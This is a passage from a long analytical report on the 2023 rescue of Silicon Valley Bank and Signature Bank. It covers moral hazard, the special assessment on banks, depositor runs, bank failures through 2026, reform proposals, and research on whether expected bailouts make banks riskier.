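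Both boards voted unanimously, although Federal Reserve staff had warned that the step could worsen moral hazard and weaken market discipline at many banks. GAO's 2023 review described the agencies' reasoning but did not evaluate it.

### Who got their money back

On Sunday evening the Treasury, Fed, and FDIC (2023) jointly announced that all depositors at both banks would get all their money. They left shareholders and "certain unsecured debtholders" without protection and removed the banks' senior managers. The FDIC is now suing 17 former SVB executives and directors, including former chief executive Gregory Becker, for billions of dollars, alleging gross negligence and breaches of duty.

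SVB's parent company was also a depositor at the bank. A trust that took over the parent's claims demanded $1.71 billion, which the FDIC disputed. In August 2026 Freeman ruled that the trust could not pursue the claim. The parent had run the bank through its own officers, she wrote, and "must live with the consequences". If the ruling stands, the deposit claim will not offset any of the parent's losses as the bank's owner.

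Regulators treated owners and managers much more harshly than those at Citigroup, partly because of the 2010 law. If the 2023 certifications increased moral hazard, they did so mostly through depositors, whose expectation of protection makes a bank's funding cheaper before it fails.

### The cost, and who paid it

The FDIC's latest estimate of the cost of protecting uninsured depositors, as of September 30, 2025, is $16.7 billion, down from about $19.2 billion in March 2023. In both 2024 and 2025, the FDIC cut the amount it needs to recover from banks, according to an FDIC finance report. The cost estimate could fall again because it assumes that the FDIC loses the whole $1.71 billion claim. If Freeman's ruling becomes final and nothing else changes, the cost will be about $15 billion.

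SVB and Signature had already lost this money before the rescue, and the exception shifted the loss from depositors to other banks. GAO's figures allow a rough estimate of the loss that depositors avoided. The FDIC took over about $119 billion in deposits from SVB, 88 percent of them uninsured, and $88.6 billion from Signature, 67 percent of them uninsured. A $16.7 billion loss spread over those roughly $164 billion in uninsured deposits would have averaged about 10 cents on the dollar. On March 10, some companies sold their claims on SVB for 90 cents on the dollar to make payroll. That 10-cent discount was close to the estimated loss, although it also compensated buyers for the wait and the uncertainty.

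Banks paid through a special assessment. Under the FDIC's *Special Assessment Collection* (2025), a rule that revised the final payment, the steps are:

1. The FDIC takes each banking organisation's uninsured deposits as of December 31, 2022.
2. It subtracts the first $5 billion, which exempts most small banks.
3. It charges 0.0336 percent of the remainder in each of seven quarters and 0.0297 percent in the eighth.

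An organisation with $25 billion in uninsured deposits would therefore pay about 0.265 percent of $20 billion, or $53 million, over two years. The original charge applied to 114 banking organisations. Mergers had cut the number to 110 by September 2025, when the FDIC insured 4,388 institutions. If the FDIC has collected too much when the lawsuit ends, it will reduce the regular insurance charges of the banks that paid.

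The agencies had promised that taxpayers would bear no losses from SVB's resolution. The assessment kept that promise only in a narrow sense, because banks can pass some of the cost on to customers. It also does little to discourage risk. It charges banks with many uninsured deposits, whose customers were among the most likely to run, so it roughly follows who benefited. But a cautious bank pays as much as a reckless one with the same deposits, and no bank could reduce its bill by changing its behaviour after the rescue. Banks that expect the same formula next time have only a weak incentive to hold fewer uninsured deposits, because the charge is about a quarter of one percent and payable only if another rescue happens.

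### How the markets recovered

GAO's 2025 review compared financial indicators before and after the weekend. Deposits at banks outside the largest 25 fell for two weeks after March 8, then began to recover, and were just below their earlier level by the end of 2023. Borrowing by these banks jumped in the week of the failures and fell back sharply by the end of March. Broad measures of financial conditions had also eased by the end of March.

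Confidence in regional banks took longer to return. GAO found that the price of insurance against default by 11 regional-bank parent companies kept rising until the end of March, more than two weeks after the guarantee, and mostly stayed above its 2022 level for the rest of 2023. First Republic, another large regional bank, failed later in 2023.

GAO concluded that the FDIC's actions likely helped prevent further instability. It could not measure by how much, because the Federal Reserve announced an emergency lending scheme, the Bank Term Funding Program, the same evening. Banks could borrow from it for up to a year against the face value of government bonds and other safe securities. A bank whose bonds had lost market value could therefore raise cash to repay depositors without selling at a loss. Lending under the programme reached about $79 billion in early April, and the Treasury pledged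 $25 billion to cover possible losses.

The lending programme also created moral hazard, because lending against bonds at face value protects banks from losses on long-term bonds bought before interest rates rise. The Federal Reserve limited this by accepting only securities that the bank already owned on March 12, so nobody could buy bonds at a discount afterwards and borrow their full face value. It also lent only to banks it judged generally sound, and could claim a borrower's other assets if the collateral did not cover the loan. These limits did not remove the expectation that the Federal Reserve might offer similar terms in another crisis.

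### Was the emergency finding needed?

The strongest evidence for the finding is what officials knew by Sunday. The Treasury had learned that depositors were running from other banks that weekend. Federal Reserve staff wrote that several sizeable banks had faced or were facing "fatal runs" and could not meet daily withdrawals. Staff doubted that other banks could safely raise equity, because SVB's attempt to do so had just caused a panic.

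The Congressional Research Service raises the opposite possibility, arguing that the failure of two mid-sized banks posed little risk by itself and that other banks might have withstood the withdrawals without help. Officials acted before this could be tested. GAO's data give this view some support. The jump in expected stock market volatility was smaller than several in 2022, and financial conditions stayed looser than their average since 1971. But both would also be expected if the intervention worked.

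The lending programme might also have been enough without the guarantee. It lent cash to banks that had good securities, which could have reassured depositors that their own bank could pay them. But it would not have helped SVB's customers, and any losses they suffered could have frightened depositors at banks without enough eligible securities. Officials considered the two measures in parallel and announced them together, so nobody can tell whether one alone would have worked.

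Officials also had good reason to act under uncertainty. Suppose they saw a 5 percent chance that losses for SVB's depositors would start a crisis costing the economy $500 billion. Preventing those losses would be worth $25 billion on average. The $16.7 billion hardly counts against this, since someone had to bear that loss anyway. To justify refusing, officials would have had to argue that moral hazard from the rescue would later cost more than $25 billion. Nobody had estimated that cost, while the danger of a run was immediate. Under these conditions, officials will tend to intervene even if they all take moral hazard seriously.

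### The evidence for moral hazard

GAO's 2025 review, the official assessment of the rescue's effect on incentives, found that the systemic-risk exception can reduce depositors' monitoring and encourage banks to make riskier investments and loans. It based this finding on 18 studies, nearly all published before SVB failed, and on interviews with four academics, whom it describes as a "nongeneralizable sample". GAO judged the studies' methods sound. Its own data show how markets and deposits moved during the crisis, but it did not test whether banks took more risk or large depositors became less careful after March 2023.

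The review gives a good reason to worry about moral hazard from the 2023 decision but does not show that the decision caused any. It resembles GAO's 2010 report in this respect. The size of the problem depends on how much discipline large depositors imposed on banks before the rescue, because a guarantee can only weaken discipline that already exists.

### Do large depositors watch their banks?

The cap on deposit insurance rests partly on the assumption that large depositors check whether their banks are safe. If they do, guaranteeing every deposit at SVB and Signature gave large depositors at other banks reason to stop.

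Paul Kupiec, an economist at the American Enterprise Institute, questions whether large depositors really monitor banks. SVB's history gives reason for doubt, since its uninsured deposits grew quickly while it was building up its interest rate risk. Its supervisors had access to confidential records and still did not downgrade it until June 2022, so it's hard to see how the finance manager of a small software company could have done better. Many of these customers also held the money to pay bills, and FDIC officials told GAO that businesses find it difficult to spread payment accounts over several banks. Such accounts also typically pay no extra return for risk, which removes one of the usual reasons to compare banks.

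The run does not prove that depositors were paying attention, because running requires little knowledge of a bank. Suppose a company with $10 million at SVB on March 9 thought the bank had a 50 percent chance of failing and that, if it failed, officials were 90 percent likely to protect all depositors. Without protection, the company would lose 10 percent of its balance. Its expected loss was 0.5 × 0.1 × 10 percent, or 0.5 percent of the balance, or $50,000. Moving the money cost almost nothing, so even a company that was nearly sure of a rescue had reason to leave once it heard that others were worried.

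The economists Briana Chang, Ing-Haw Cheng and Harrison Hong argue that riskier banks tend to have more uninsured deposits because of business ties. A bank that lends to businesses and provides them with other services also tends to hold their cash, and lending to those businesses can be risky. This could explain why riskier banks don't have fewer uninsured deposits, as one might expect if large depositors were restraining them. SVB fits this description, since its strategy of serving start-ups brought in both concentrated business and large deposits. Two failed banks cannot establish a general pattern, because many others may have had large deposits and managed them well. But if the argument is right, a high share of uninsured deposits at a risky bank doesn't show that depositors approved of the risk or expected a rescue, since they may simply have kept their money where they did business.

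If business ties explain most large deposits, protecting them in 2023 may have reduced day-to-day monitoring only slightly. Even so, inattentive depositors can restrain a bank if its managers know that bad news could lead them to withdraw their money within a day. SVB's managers evidently did not fear this enough, but managers elsewhere might, and would then have a reason to hold more cash and fewer long-term bonds. A guarantee weakens that fear if managers expect it to prevent a run.

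## How depositors, banks and lawmakers responded after 2023

Officials had guaranteed all deposits at SVB and Signature but not at other banks, whose customers had to judge whether officials would do the same for them. On March 16, 2023, Yellen told the Senate Finance Committee that officials would cover large deposits at another failed bank only if they found that not covering them would create systemic risk. On March 21, she told a bankers' conference that officials might act again if smaller banks suffered runs that threatened to spread. The next day, she told senators that she had not considered a blanket guarantee.

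These statements were consistent with the law. They also implied that a large depositor was safer if several banks were in trouble at once than if one bank failed alone.

### Where depositors moved their money

Depositors did not behave as if every bank now had the same protection. Caglio, Dlugosz and Rezende (2024), in *Flight to Safety in the Regional Bank Crisis of 2023*, used confidential weekly data on American banks and found that deposits grew faster at large banks than at small and regional ones during the weeks of heightened stress, although the large banks did not raise the rates they paid. The gap remained after adjusting for differences in uninsured deposits and unrealised losses. The banks that lost the most deposits did not get them back, and they lent less over the following months.

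Depositors who expected officials to protect everyone would have had little reason to move their money. The flows to the largest banks fit the theory that people were surer of a rescue there, and they gave those banks cheap funding. But customers may also have thought large banks safer for other reasons, such as stricter supervision, and the data cannot separate these motives.

Some depositors looked for formal insurance. Total deposits fell in the first quarter of 2023 while insured deposits rose, according to FDIC figures in FOX Business' *Banking crisis caused US bank deposits to fall* (2023).

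### First Republic

First Republic, a San Francisco bank with many wealthy customers, held about 74 percent of its deposits above the insurance limit. FDIC staff measured the run on the bank in *Dissecting Depositor Flight* (May 2026). The bank lost 36 percent of its deposits between March 7 and March 17, 2023, American Banker reported. It would have lost nearly 54 percent if 11 large banks had not deposited $30 billion of their own money there.

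Most of the withdrawals at the three banks in the study came between March 9 and March 14, according to Banking Dive. The run therefore continued after officials announced the guarantee on March 12. First Republic's customers may still have thought a rescue likely, since even a depositor who was nearly sure of protection had reason to leave, as at SVB.

California's regulator closed First Republic on May 1, and the FDIC sold it to JPMorgan Chase the same day. JPMorgan took over all the deposits, including those from other large banks. The FDIC agreed to share losses on many of the loans and initially estimated that the failure would cost its insurance fund about $13 billion. Officials did not need the systemic risk exception because the FDIC judged JPMorgan's bid the cheapest option for the fund.

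Large depositors fared the same as they had at SVB. This time the ordinary insurance fund covered the loss, so there was no special assessment, and the country's largest bank became larger.

### Small banks whose large depositors lost money

The least-cost rule can also leave depositors with losses, as it did at First National Bank of Lindsay, a one-office bank in Oklahoma with $108 million in assets. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks, closed it on October 18, 2024, and reported that its examiners had found false records and signs of fraud (OCC, 2024). About $7.1 million of the bank's $97.5 million in deposits exceeded the insurance limit, according to Southwest Ledger's *Fraud eyed in closure of Lindsay bank; assets sold to Duncan bank* (2024). The FDIC (2024) gave depositors access to half of their uninsured money the next Monday and told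 them the amount could increase.

FDIC's *Bid Summary for The First National Bank of Lindsay, Lindsay OK* (2024) lists seven bids, four of them for all the deposits, including the uninsured ones. One of those four offered a premium of 7.51 percent, while the winner offered 6.67 percent and took only the insured deposits.

The June deposit figures give a rough idea of why the higher premium lost:

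- The bid for all deposits would have brought in 7.51 percent of $97.5 million, or about $7.3 million.
- The winning bid brought in 6.67 percent of the $90.4 million in insured deposits, or about $6.0 million.
- Protecting the uninsured deposits would have cost the fund about $3.6 million, if those depositors could otherwise expect to recover half of the $7.1 million.

The fund would have received $1.3 million more but spent $3.6 million more. By this calculation, the bid for all the deposits would have won only if large depositors' expected losses had been less than about 18 percent. The real comparison also depended on which assets each bidder wanted, but the example shows why large depositors usually do better when a bank has sound assets and customers whom other banks want.

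Lindsay's depositors could hardly have protected themselves by studying the bank, since its records were false. Other customers may have learned from their losses to keep less than $250,000 at one bank, but not how to tell a sound bank from a bad one.

Two banks failed in 2024 and two in 2025, according to Banking Dive (2026), and seven more had failed by late November 2026. Buyers took all or nearly all the deposits at five of the seven: a Chicago bank (American Banker, *Chicago bank becomes first failure of 2026*, 2026), a Kansas bank (FDIC, 2026), two very small institutions (Orrick, 2026; Orrick, *Philadelphia-based community bank closes, enters FDIC receivership*) and Nano Banc in California. Dhaliwal, Shah and Emory (2026) noted in *Calif. Bank Seizure Puts Governance Scrutiny In Focus* that no depositor at Nano Banc lost money.

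| Closed in 2026 | Bank | Size | Deposits the buyer took |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Metropolitan Capital, Illinois | $261 million in assets | All |
| May 1 | Community Bank and Trust – West Georgia | $288 million in assets | Insured deposits only |
| July 10 | A savings and loan association in Indiana | $3.7 million in assets | All |
| July 17 | Small Business Bank, Kansas | $73 million in assets | Substantially all |
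| August 21 | A community bank in Philadelphia | $68 million in assets | All |
| September 25 | Nano Banc, California | About $690 million in assets | All |
| November 27 | United Fidelity, Indiana | Largest failure since 2024 | Most |

About $27 million of the Georgia bank's $268 million in deposits was above the insurance limit. The FDIC offered those customers no immediate payment and said only that it might pay them later from the sale of the bank's remaining assets (*Anchor Bank Assumes Insured Deposits of Community Bank and Trust*, 2026). It expected the failure to cost its fund about $97 million.

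United Fidelity was a much larger case, the biggest U.S. bank closure since 2024 (Duster, 2026, *Federal regulators close United Fidelity in biggest U.S. bank closure since 2024*). The FDIC expected it to cost the fund $1.83 billion. First Citizens, which had bought SVB in 2023, took most of the deposits (Williams, 2026, *FDIC takes over failed United Fidelity Bank*). It is not clear from this whether any large depositors will lose money.

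### What a large depositor could reasonably conclude

A customer with money above the insurance limit at a small bank is unlikely to be protected by an emergency finding, because a small bank's failure rarely endangers anyone else. Protection depends on whether a buyer wants all the deposits at a price that passes the least-cost test. Even so, the average expected loss is small. The FDIC insured 4,388 institutions in September 2025, so seven failures in 2026 amount to about one bank in 630. If large depositors lose half of their uninsured money in one of those seven failures, $1 million of uninsured money spread evenly across all banks would lose about $110 a year on average. Few finance managers would spend much time monitoring banks to save that amount. Customers of a visibly weak bank face a much higher risk, but they can move their money.

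When three mid-sized banks failed within eight weeks in 2023, officials covered every depositor at SVB and Signature, and a buyer took on all of First Republic's deposits. But officials based their March decision on the danger to other banks, so customers cannot be confident of the same protection if a bank of that size fails in a calm year. They also cannot be sure that a buyer will step in, as one did for First Republic.

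Depositors at very large banks can reasonably expect some form of protection, because the government rescued such banks in 2008 and because letting depositors lose money could start the panic that the systemic-risk exception exists to prevent. The events of 2023 probably changed expectations most for mid-sized banks, which few people had thought too big to fail.

### Which depositors ran

The FDIC staff study, by Karyen Chu, Nick Frazier, Christopher Martin and seven colleagues, also examined SVB and Signature. It used records of individual transactions to follow withdrawals from the three banks over the days of the run, then compared depositors by size, insurance coverage, account type and history with the bank.

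| Bank | Deposits above the insurance limit | Deposits held by the largest 0.5 percent of depositors |
|---|---|---|
| SVB | 94 percent | 39 percent |
| Signature | 76 percent | 62 percent |
| First Republic | 74 percent | 50 percent |

Customers with more than 75 percent of their money uninsured were much more likely than others to run. The largest depositors were more likely to run even after controlling for insurance coverage and account type. Many businesses also withdrew money from accounts that insurance probably covered, such as those holding homeowners' mortgage escrow payments. Customers with several accounts or a long history at the bank ran less often, but this mattered much less than deposit size or lack of insurance. Fully insured retail deposits did not fall much at any of the three banks, and in some cases they rose.

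These results partly settle whether large depositors discipline banks, since they show that depositors do so in a crisis by withdrawing their money quickly. Long business relationships may keep money at a bank in ordinary times, but they did little to keep it there in March 2023. The study covers only the run, so it cannot show whether the same customers had paid attention to the banks' risks a year earlier. It also does not test whether depositors or bank managers became more careless after the guarantee.

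### How banks changed their balance sheets

In *Pricing Tail Risks*, a Federal Reserve working paper, Seay and Kimble (2025) studied 297 listed banks. They left out banks that had failed or wound down, buyers of failed banks and the eight American banks that regulators class as globally systemic. They combined regulatory filings with daily share prices from 2022 to May 2023, and measured each bank's return against an index of regional bank shares.

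The average balance sheet of listed banks with at least $1 billion in assets changed as follows over six months:

| Share of total assets | End of 2022 | Mid-2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | 6.1% | 7.6% |
| Loans | 60.8% | 60.8% |
| Insured deposits | 44.1% | 46.3% |
| Uninsured deposits | 31.6% | 28.1% |
| Equity | 9.5% | 9.7% |

By mid-2023, these banks held more cash and relied less on funding that could be withdrawn overnight. This apparent caution is weak evidence about moral hazard. Banks that have just watched others fail will hold more cash whatever they expect from the government, and six months is too short to show what happens once the fear fades. The share of loans stayed steady, but it doesn't measure how risky those loans were.

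Banks partly replaced uninsured deposits with reciprocal deposits. A bank splits a customer's large balance into pieces of $250,000 or less and spreads them through a network of other banks, so that insurance covers the whole sum. Seay and Kimble estimated the odds that a bank was in the top quarter for growth in reciprocal deposits in the second quarter of 2023. The odds were higher for banks whose shares had done worse after SVB's failure, by about 50 percent for a return one standard deviation lower. They were also higher for banks with less cash and fewer usable securities to meet withdrawals. Seay and Kimble did not separate banks' wish to offer these accounts from customers' wish to have them.

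Reciprocal deposits make runs less likely, but they also remove customers' reason to watch the bank, much as a guaranteed rescue does in the first section's example. Banks' growing use of these accounts suggests that many customers did not want to rely on another emergency finding.

The Federal Reserve paper shows that shareholders, whom the rescue had not protected, continued to respond to risk at banks. In the days before SVB failed, banks with above-average reliance on uninsured deposits had returns about 0.6 percentage points lower than comparable banks, though the estimate is only marginally significant. Investors did not treat the combination of heavy uninsured funding and thin capital as an extra danger until SVB failed. From March 10 to the end of May, after officials had announced their support, the banks with the least usable liquidity had returns about 4.7 percentage points lower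 than comparable banks. Neither the Federal Reserve paper nor the FDIC study shows that banks took more risk because of the 2023 rescue.

### Proposals to reduce the need for another rescue

In May 2023 the FDIC responded to the runs by comparing three changes to deposit insurance: a higher limit for everyone, unlimited coverage, and a much higher limit for business payment accounts. It preferred the third option. In 2025 Senators Bill Hagerty and Angela Alsobrooks proposed insuring such accounts up to $10 million. The ordinary limit was still $250,000 at the end of July 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service. The National Archives' *Public Laws* list for 2026 includes no act through November 23 whose title refers to deposit insurance.

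This remedy would help companies that need their deposits to pay wages, which was one reason officials gave for the 2023 rescue. It could also make banks pay in advance for protection they now get free. Depositors with newly insured accounts would have less reason to watch their banks, so each bank's charge would need to reflect its risk. The FDIC study suggests that the effect on runs would be limited. Banking Dive reported that the study's cut-offs for the largest depositors were $6 million, $16 million and $49 million at the three banks, so a $10 million limit would leave much of those depositors' money uninsured.

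In August 2023, regulators also proposed requiring banks with at least $100 billion in assets to issue a minimum amount of long-term debt. Bondholders could not withdraw their money early, and if the bank failed, they would lose money before depositors did. Officials could then protect depositors at less cost, and bondholders who expected no rescue would charge a risky bank more interest. But officials might protect the bondholders too, as they planned to do at Wachovia. The regulators had not completed the rule when the administration changed in January 2025.

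A July 2023 capital proposal was not adopted either. It would have required banks of that size to count unrealised losses on securities they held for possible sale, so that shareholders would have more of their own money at stake when interest rates rose. Seay and Kimble noted in August 2025 that most banks could still ignore those losses in their main capital ratio. Stricter capital rules directly address the temptation to gamble, because they make shareholders bear more of the loss whatever depositors believe. The proposal would have missed part of the problem, since banks could still have ignored losses on securities they planned to hold until maturity.

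Better planning gives officials more alternatives than they had on the weekend SVB failed. In June 2024 the FDIC strengthened its rule on resolution plans for large banks. These plans may not assume that officials will use the systemic risk exception. In April 2025 the FDIC relaxed several requirements and asked banks to focus on the information it would need for a quick sale. A credible plan makes a low-cost closure more likely, which makes a promise not to rescue easier to believe. But a quick sale of the whole bank may still protect every depositor, as it did at First Republic.

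Congress was also considering changes to the least-cost rule. H.R. 6955, a 2026 banking bill published by the House Rules Committee, has a section headed "Least Cost Exception". The bill was not on the National Archives list of laws.

States can try to prevent the failure instead. In March 2026, California ordered Nano Banc to raise capital, find a buyer or submit a plan to liquidate within 120 days, after the bank reported a loss of about $75.3 million. The state closed the bank in September after none of this had worked. Officials then promised closer scrutiny of banks with high levels of uninsured deposits, according to Mondaq's *California Bank Seizure Signals Broader Supervisory Focus* (2026). This approach relies on supervisors to monitor banks when depositors may not, and it works only if supervisors act sooner than SVB's did.

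Congress passed one change to the exception itself, adding reporting duties for regulators and GAO in section 905 of Public Law 119-101, the 21st Century ROAD to Housing Act of July 11, 2026. The section probably grew out of a bill by Representative Al Green, which the House Financial Services Committee Democrats listed as an addition to the housing package. They said the bill was meant to identify the causes of a failure, including mistakes by managers and supervisors.

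The version of Green's bill that passed the House, the *Systemic Risk Authority Transparency Act*, required GAO to report within 60 days of a determination and again 180 days later. Under those deadlines, GAO's second report on the 2023 rescue would have been due around November 2023, but GAO did not publish its fuller review until January 2025. Faster reports may make supervisors more careful and officials readier to explain themselves, but they do not change who bears the loss. Officials deciding over a weekend would still weigh the prospect of a later report against the risk of an immediate panic.

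## Studies of whether expected rescues make banks riskier

The evidence from 2023 covers too short a period to show whether the rescue made banks more reckless. Economists have used longer records of earlier rescues and guarantees to study whether lenders expect the government to step in, and whether banks then take more risk. These are separate questions, because a bank that borrows cheaply because lenders expect a rescue may still lend cautiously.

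### What lenders charge a bank they expect officials to save

Investors want more interest on a bank's bond than on a US Treasury bond that falls due at the same time. Economists call the difference the spread and measure it in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point.

Let p be the chance that the bank fails within a year, L the share of their money that bondholders lose if nobody rescues them, and q, as before, the probability of a rescue. Investors who care only about average returns will ask for a spread of about

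p × (1 − q) × L.

The expected rescue therefore saves the bank p × q × L. If p is 4 percent, L is 50 percent and q is 0.6, the spread is 80 basis points instead of 200, a saving of 120. If p falls to 0.4 percent, the saving shrinks to 12 basis points, even though investors are just as sure of a rescue. A small saving in calm years therefore does not show that investors have stopped expecting rescues.

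Nobody can observe q directly, so most researchers estimate the saving by comparing the spreads of large and small banks after adjusting for differences in risk. But large banks' bonds are easier to sell and their businesses are often more diverse, so investors may accept lower interest from them for reasons unrelated to a rescue.

Other researchers use credit ratings. An agency may give a bank one rating based on its own strength and a higher one that assumes government support, and researchers can estimate how much interest the higher rating saves the bank. This method works only if investors pay attention to ratings, and the large investors GAO interviewed said that ratings had little effect on their views. The estimate also depends on which agency's ratings are used. Moody's, for example, removed expected government support from its ratings of American bank holding companies in 2013.

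A few researchers use a bank's share price to calculate what insurance against its default should cost if nobody expected a rescue, then compare the result with the insurance's actual price. The method assumes that shareholders expect nothing from a rescue. That assumption fits Citigroup poorly because its shareholders kept a stake after the government stepped in.

### GAO's 42 models

GAO's *Large Bank Holding Companies* (2014) reviewed 16 studies that used these methods. Most found that the largest institutions borrowed more cheaply than smaller ones during the financial crisis and that the gap then narrowed. One study estimated the advantage on bonds at roughly 100 basis points in 2009 and 40 in 2011. JPMorgan Chase employees wrote one of the studies and a trade association of the largest banks sponsored two others, so some of the researchers had an interest in the results.

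GAO also made its own estimates from the bonds of American bank holding companies. For each year from 2006 to 2013, it ran 42 statistical models that differed in how they measured size, risk or how easily a bond could be sold. It then compared what a company with $1 trillion in assets would pay on its bonds with what a similar company with $10 billion would pay.

All 42 models showed the larger company paying less in 2008 and 2009, but they disagreed widely about the amount. The estimates for 2008 ran from 17 to 630 basis points. On $1 billion of borrowing, that is a saving of between $1.7 million and $63 million a year. By 2013, 30 of the models showed the larger company paying more. The result for that year depended heavily on how GAO defined a large bank:

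| Measure of size | Estimated cost to the $1 trillion company in 2013, compared with the $10 billion company |
|---|---|
| Total assets | 23 to 59 basis points more |
| Official list of globally systemic banks | Between 11 less and 36 more |
| Total assets and their square | Between 52 less and 4 more |
| Whether assets are $50 billion or more | 161 to 196 basis points less |

The last measure treats companies with $60 billion and $1 trillion in assets as the same size, so it is a poor guide to the very largest banks. Even without it, the models give conflicting results on whether the advantage had disappeared.

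Among companies with high credit risk, most of GAO's models showed the larger ones borrowing more cheaply in every year of the study. When GAO assumed that the risk levels of 2008 had returned in 2013, most models again showed larger companies borrowing more cheaply. This fits the formula above, in which an expected rescue is worth more when failure is more likely. GAO warned that its estimates could not separate investors' views on the chance of failure from their views on the chance of a rescue.

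### Did the 2008 rescues raise expectations?

Berndt, Duffie and Zhu (2025), in *The Decline of Too Big to Fail*, tried to make that separation for the large American banks that regulators class as globally systemic. They estimated that, after adjusting for the risk of insolvency, these banks paid roughly 170 percent more for wholesale debt (money borrowed in financial markets) after the financial crisis than before it. They concluded that creditors had come to think a rescue much less likely and expected larger losses if such a bank approached insolvency.

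In the simple formula, if p and L stay the same, the spread depends only on 1 − q, so a 170 percent increase makes 1 − q 2.7 times as large. If q had been 0.8 before the crisis, 1 − q would have risen from 0.2 to 0.54, and q would have fallen to 0.46. Berndt and colleagues used a more elaborate model, so these figures are only illustrative. In the first section's example, the bank gambles only if q is above 0.625, so a fall of that size would stop it from gambling. The Australian National University, where two of the three authors work, summarised the result by saying that the likelihood of the government letting an insolvent giant bank go without a bailout had more than doubled.

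This is the opposite of what many people feared in 2008, as the American Economic Association's *Still too big to fail* (2025) noted. One explanation for the decline is that expectations of a rescue were already very high before the crisis. Duffie, one of the three authors, has written that creditors had lent to the largest financial firms at "razor thin credit spreads" because they appeared to believe the government would not let these firms fail. Lehman's bankruptcy then showed creditors that the government might let a large firm fail.

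Changes in the law may also have contributed. Some large investors told GAO in 2014 that the procedure for closing big firms was credible, but others doubted it would work if several failed together. By then, two of the three main rating agencies had reduced or removed the government support they assumed in rating some large banks.

The data cover only the largest banks and run from 2001 to 2022, before Silicon Valley Bank failed. Expectations of a rescue could have fallen for those banks and risen in 2023 for the mid-sized banks whose depositors officials protected.

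### Why cheap funding can make a bank more careful

In theory, a guarantee can make a bank either riskier or safer. Lenders who feel safe stop charging for risk, which tempts the bank to take more of it. But being able to count on cheap funding year after year also raises the value of the bank's future business, known as its charter value or franchise value, which shareholders lose if the bank fails.

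The first section's hypothetical bank shows how these effects compete. With a rescue certain, shareholders expected 18 from the risky asset and 15 from the safe one, so they gained 3 by gambling. Now suppose the bank's future business is worth F to them if it survives. The risky asset destroys that value with probability 0.4, an expected loss of 0.4F. If F is more than 7.5, this loss exceeds the gain of 3, and shareholders prefer the safe asset even though their depositors are certain of protection.

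A permanent guarantee can raise F, but a single rescue that nobody expects to be repeated does not. Removing a guarantee can therefore discourage gambling, because lenders begin to charge for risk, but it can also encourage gambling, because the bank has less to lose. Which effect is stronger is an empirical question, and a court case in Germany provided some evidence.

### German savings banks after they lost their guarantee

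Germany has hundreds of savings banks, owned by local governments, which take deposits and lend to households and small firms in their own area. Public guarantees used to cover their debts. Commercial banks complained that this was an unfair advantage, and the European Union took legal action. A decision in July 2001 phased out the guarantees. Savings banks could keep issuing guaranteed debt until July 2005, provided that it fell due by the end of 2015, but lenders bore the risk on any debt issued after July 2005.

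Researchers value this episode because Germany did not withdraw the guarantee in response to a banking crisis. Governments usually grant guarantees during a crisis, and the crisis itself changes how banks behave. The savings banks were also small, averaging 1.8 billion euros in assets, so lenders were unlikely to assume they were too big to fail once the guarantee was gone.

*The Impact of Public Guarantees on Bank Risk Taking* (Gropp, Gruendl and Guettler, 2012) examined all 452 banks in the savings bank association from 1996 to 2006. The researchers used the accounts of 87,702 business borrowers to calculate a standard score of financial health based on profits, debts, sales and similar figures. They chose the accounts over the banks' own ratings because a bank might grade its borrowers differently after the guarantee ended.

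After 2001, the average borrower's score was 7.7 percent higher, which means lower risk, and the average loan was 17.5 percent smaller. Borrowers paid 88 basis points more in interest, although they were safer. Savings banks dropped some of their riskiest customers and became stricter with new ones, and the change was greater for new borrowers.

Germany went into recession in 2002, which may have made all banks more cautious, so Gropp and colleagues made two further comparisons. The average borrower's score improved by 0.29 at savings banks that had lent to riskier borrowers before 2001, and by 0.08 at the other savings banks. The researchers also compared savings banks with 877 other German banks that had never had the guarantee. The year-to-year variation in returns fell from 0.23 to 0.16 percent of assets at the savings banks and rose from 0.14 to 0.29 percent at the others.

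Investors noticed the change too. The average spread on savings banks' bonds rose from 45 to 51 basis points around the decision, while the spread on other banks' bonds barely changed. Savings banks then relied more on deposits and less on risk-sensitive debt. Moral hazard theory predicts these steps. The figures come from a 2012 draft, and Gropp and colleagues reported the same main conclusions in the published 2014 study.

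The researchers could not match a loan to the bank that made it, because the association protected customers' identities by linking borrowers only to groups of 5 to 12 savings banks. They also had no borrower accounts for the 877 other banks. Some customers whom savings banks turned away may have gone to those banks, which would have made the other banks riskier and exaggerated the difference between them and the savings banks. In December 2003 the savings banks' support fund announced that it would charge riskier members more. Gropp and colleagues found that savings banks had already cut their risk by then, but they could not tell how much of the later improvement came from the new charges.

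Another study of the same reform came to the opposite conclusion. *Abolishing Public Guarantees in the Absence of Market Discipline* attributes the savings banks' higher borrowing costs to their links with the Landesbanken, large regional banks that lost their guarantees at the same time. It argues that the Landesbanken passed on their own higher costs, so the savings banks' future business became less valuable and they took more risk. A study presented at ZEW, a German economic research institute, supports part of this argument, describing how the Landesbanken lost part of their credit rating and franchise value and then paid more to borrow.

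In both studies, borrowing became more expensive, but they differ on why and on what the banks did next. Gropp and colleagues have more direct evidence about lending because they use borrowers' accounts. Still, the disagreement means a government cannot assume that withdrawing a guarantee will always make banks safer. The result may depend on how much a bank still has to lose.

### Rescue expectations across German banks

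Only banks in trouble need rescuing, so comparing rescued banks with others can't show whether expecting a rescue makes a bank riskier. Dam and Koetter (2012) tried to get around this problem in *Bank Bailouts and Moral Hazard*, using German records from 1995 to 2006. German banks belong to associations whose insurance funds can put capital into a struggling member. In an average year, about 8 percent of banks were in official distress, meaning their survival was in danger without support. About three-quarters of those received capital, and the others merged with stronger banks.

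Dam and Koetter worked in two steps:

1. They looked at banks in distress and estimated which ones were likely to get capital, given their size, finances, region and local politics. A rescue was less likely around state elections and more likely in states where the funds had often rescued banks before.
2. They used that pattern to estimate the chance of a rescue for every bank, including healthy ones. They then tested whether banks with a higher chance were more likely to get into distress.

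A bank's size could affect both its risk and its chance of a rescue, so comparing banks of different sizes could not show whether expected rescues made them riskier. Dam and Koetter therefore relied on local politics. They assumed that an approaching election changed the chance of a rescue but had no direct effect on how a bank lent.

They found that a rise of two standard deviations in the expected chance of a rescue, roughly the difference between banks with low and high expectations, raised the probability of distress by about two-fifths, from 6.6 to 9.4 percent. An earlier version of the paper, *Bank bailouts, interventions, and moral hazard* (2011), put the expected chance of a rescue at about 38 percent for banks with low expectations and about 89 percent for those with high expectations. It also found the same effect on banks' bad loans and distance from insolvency, but none on their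 core capital ratios.

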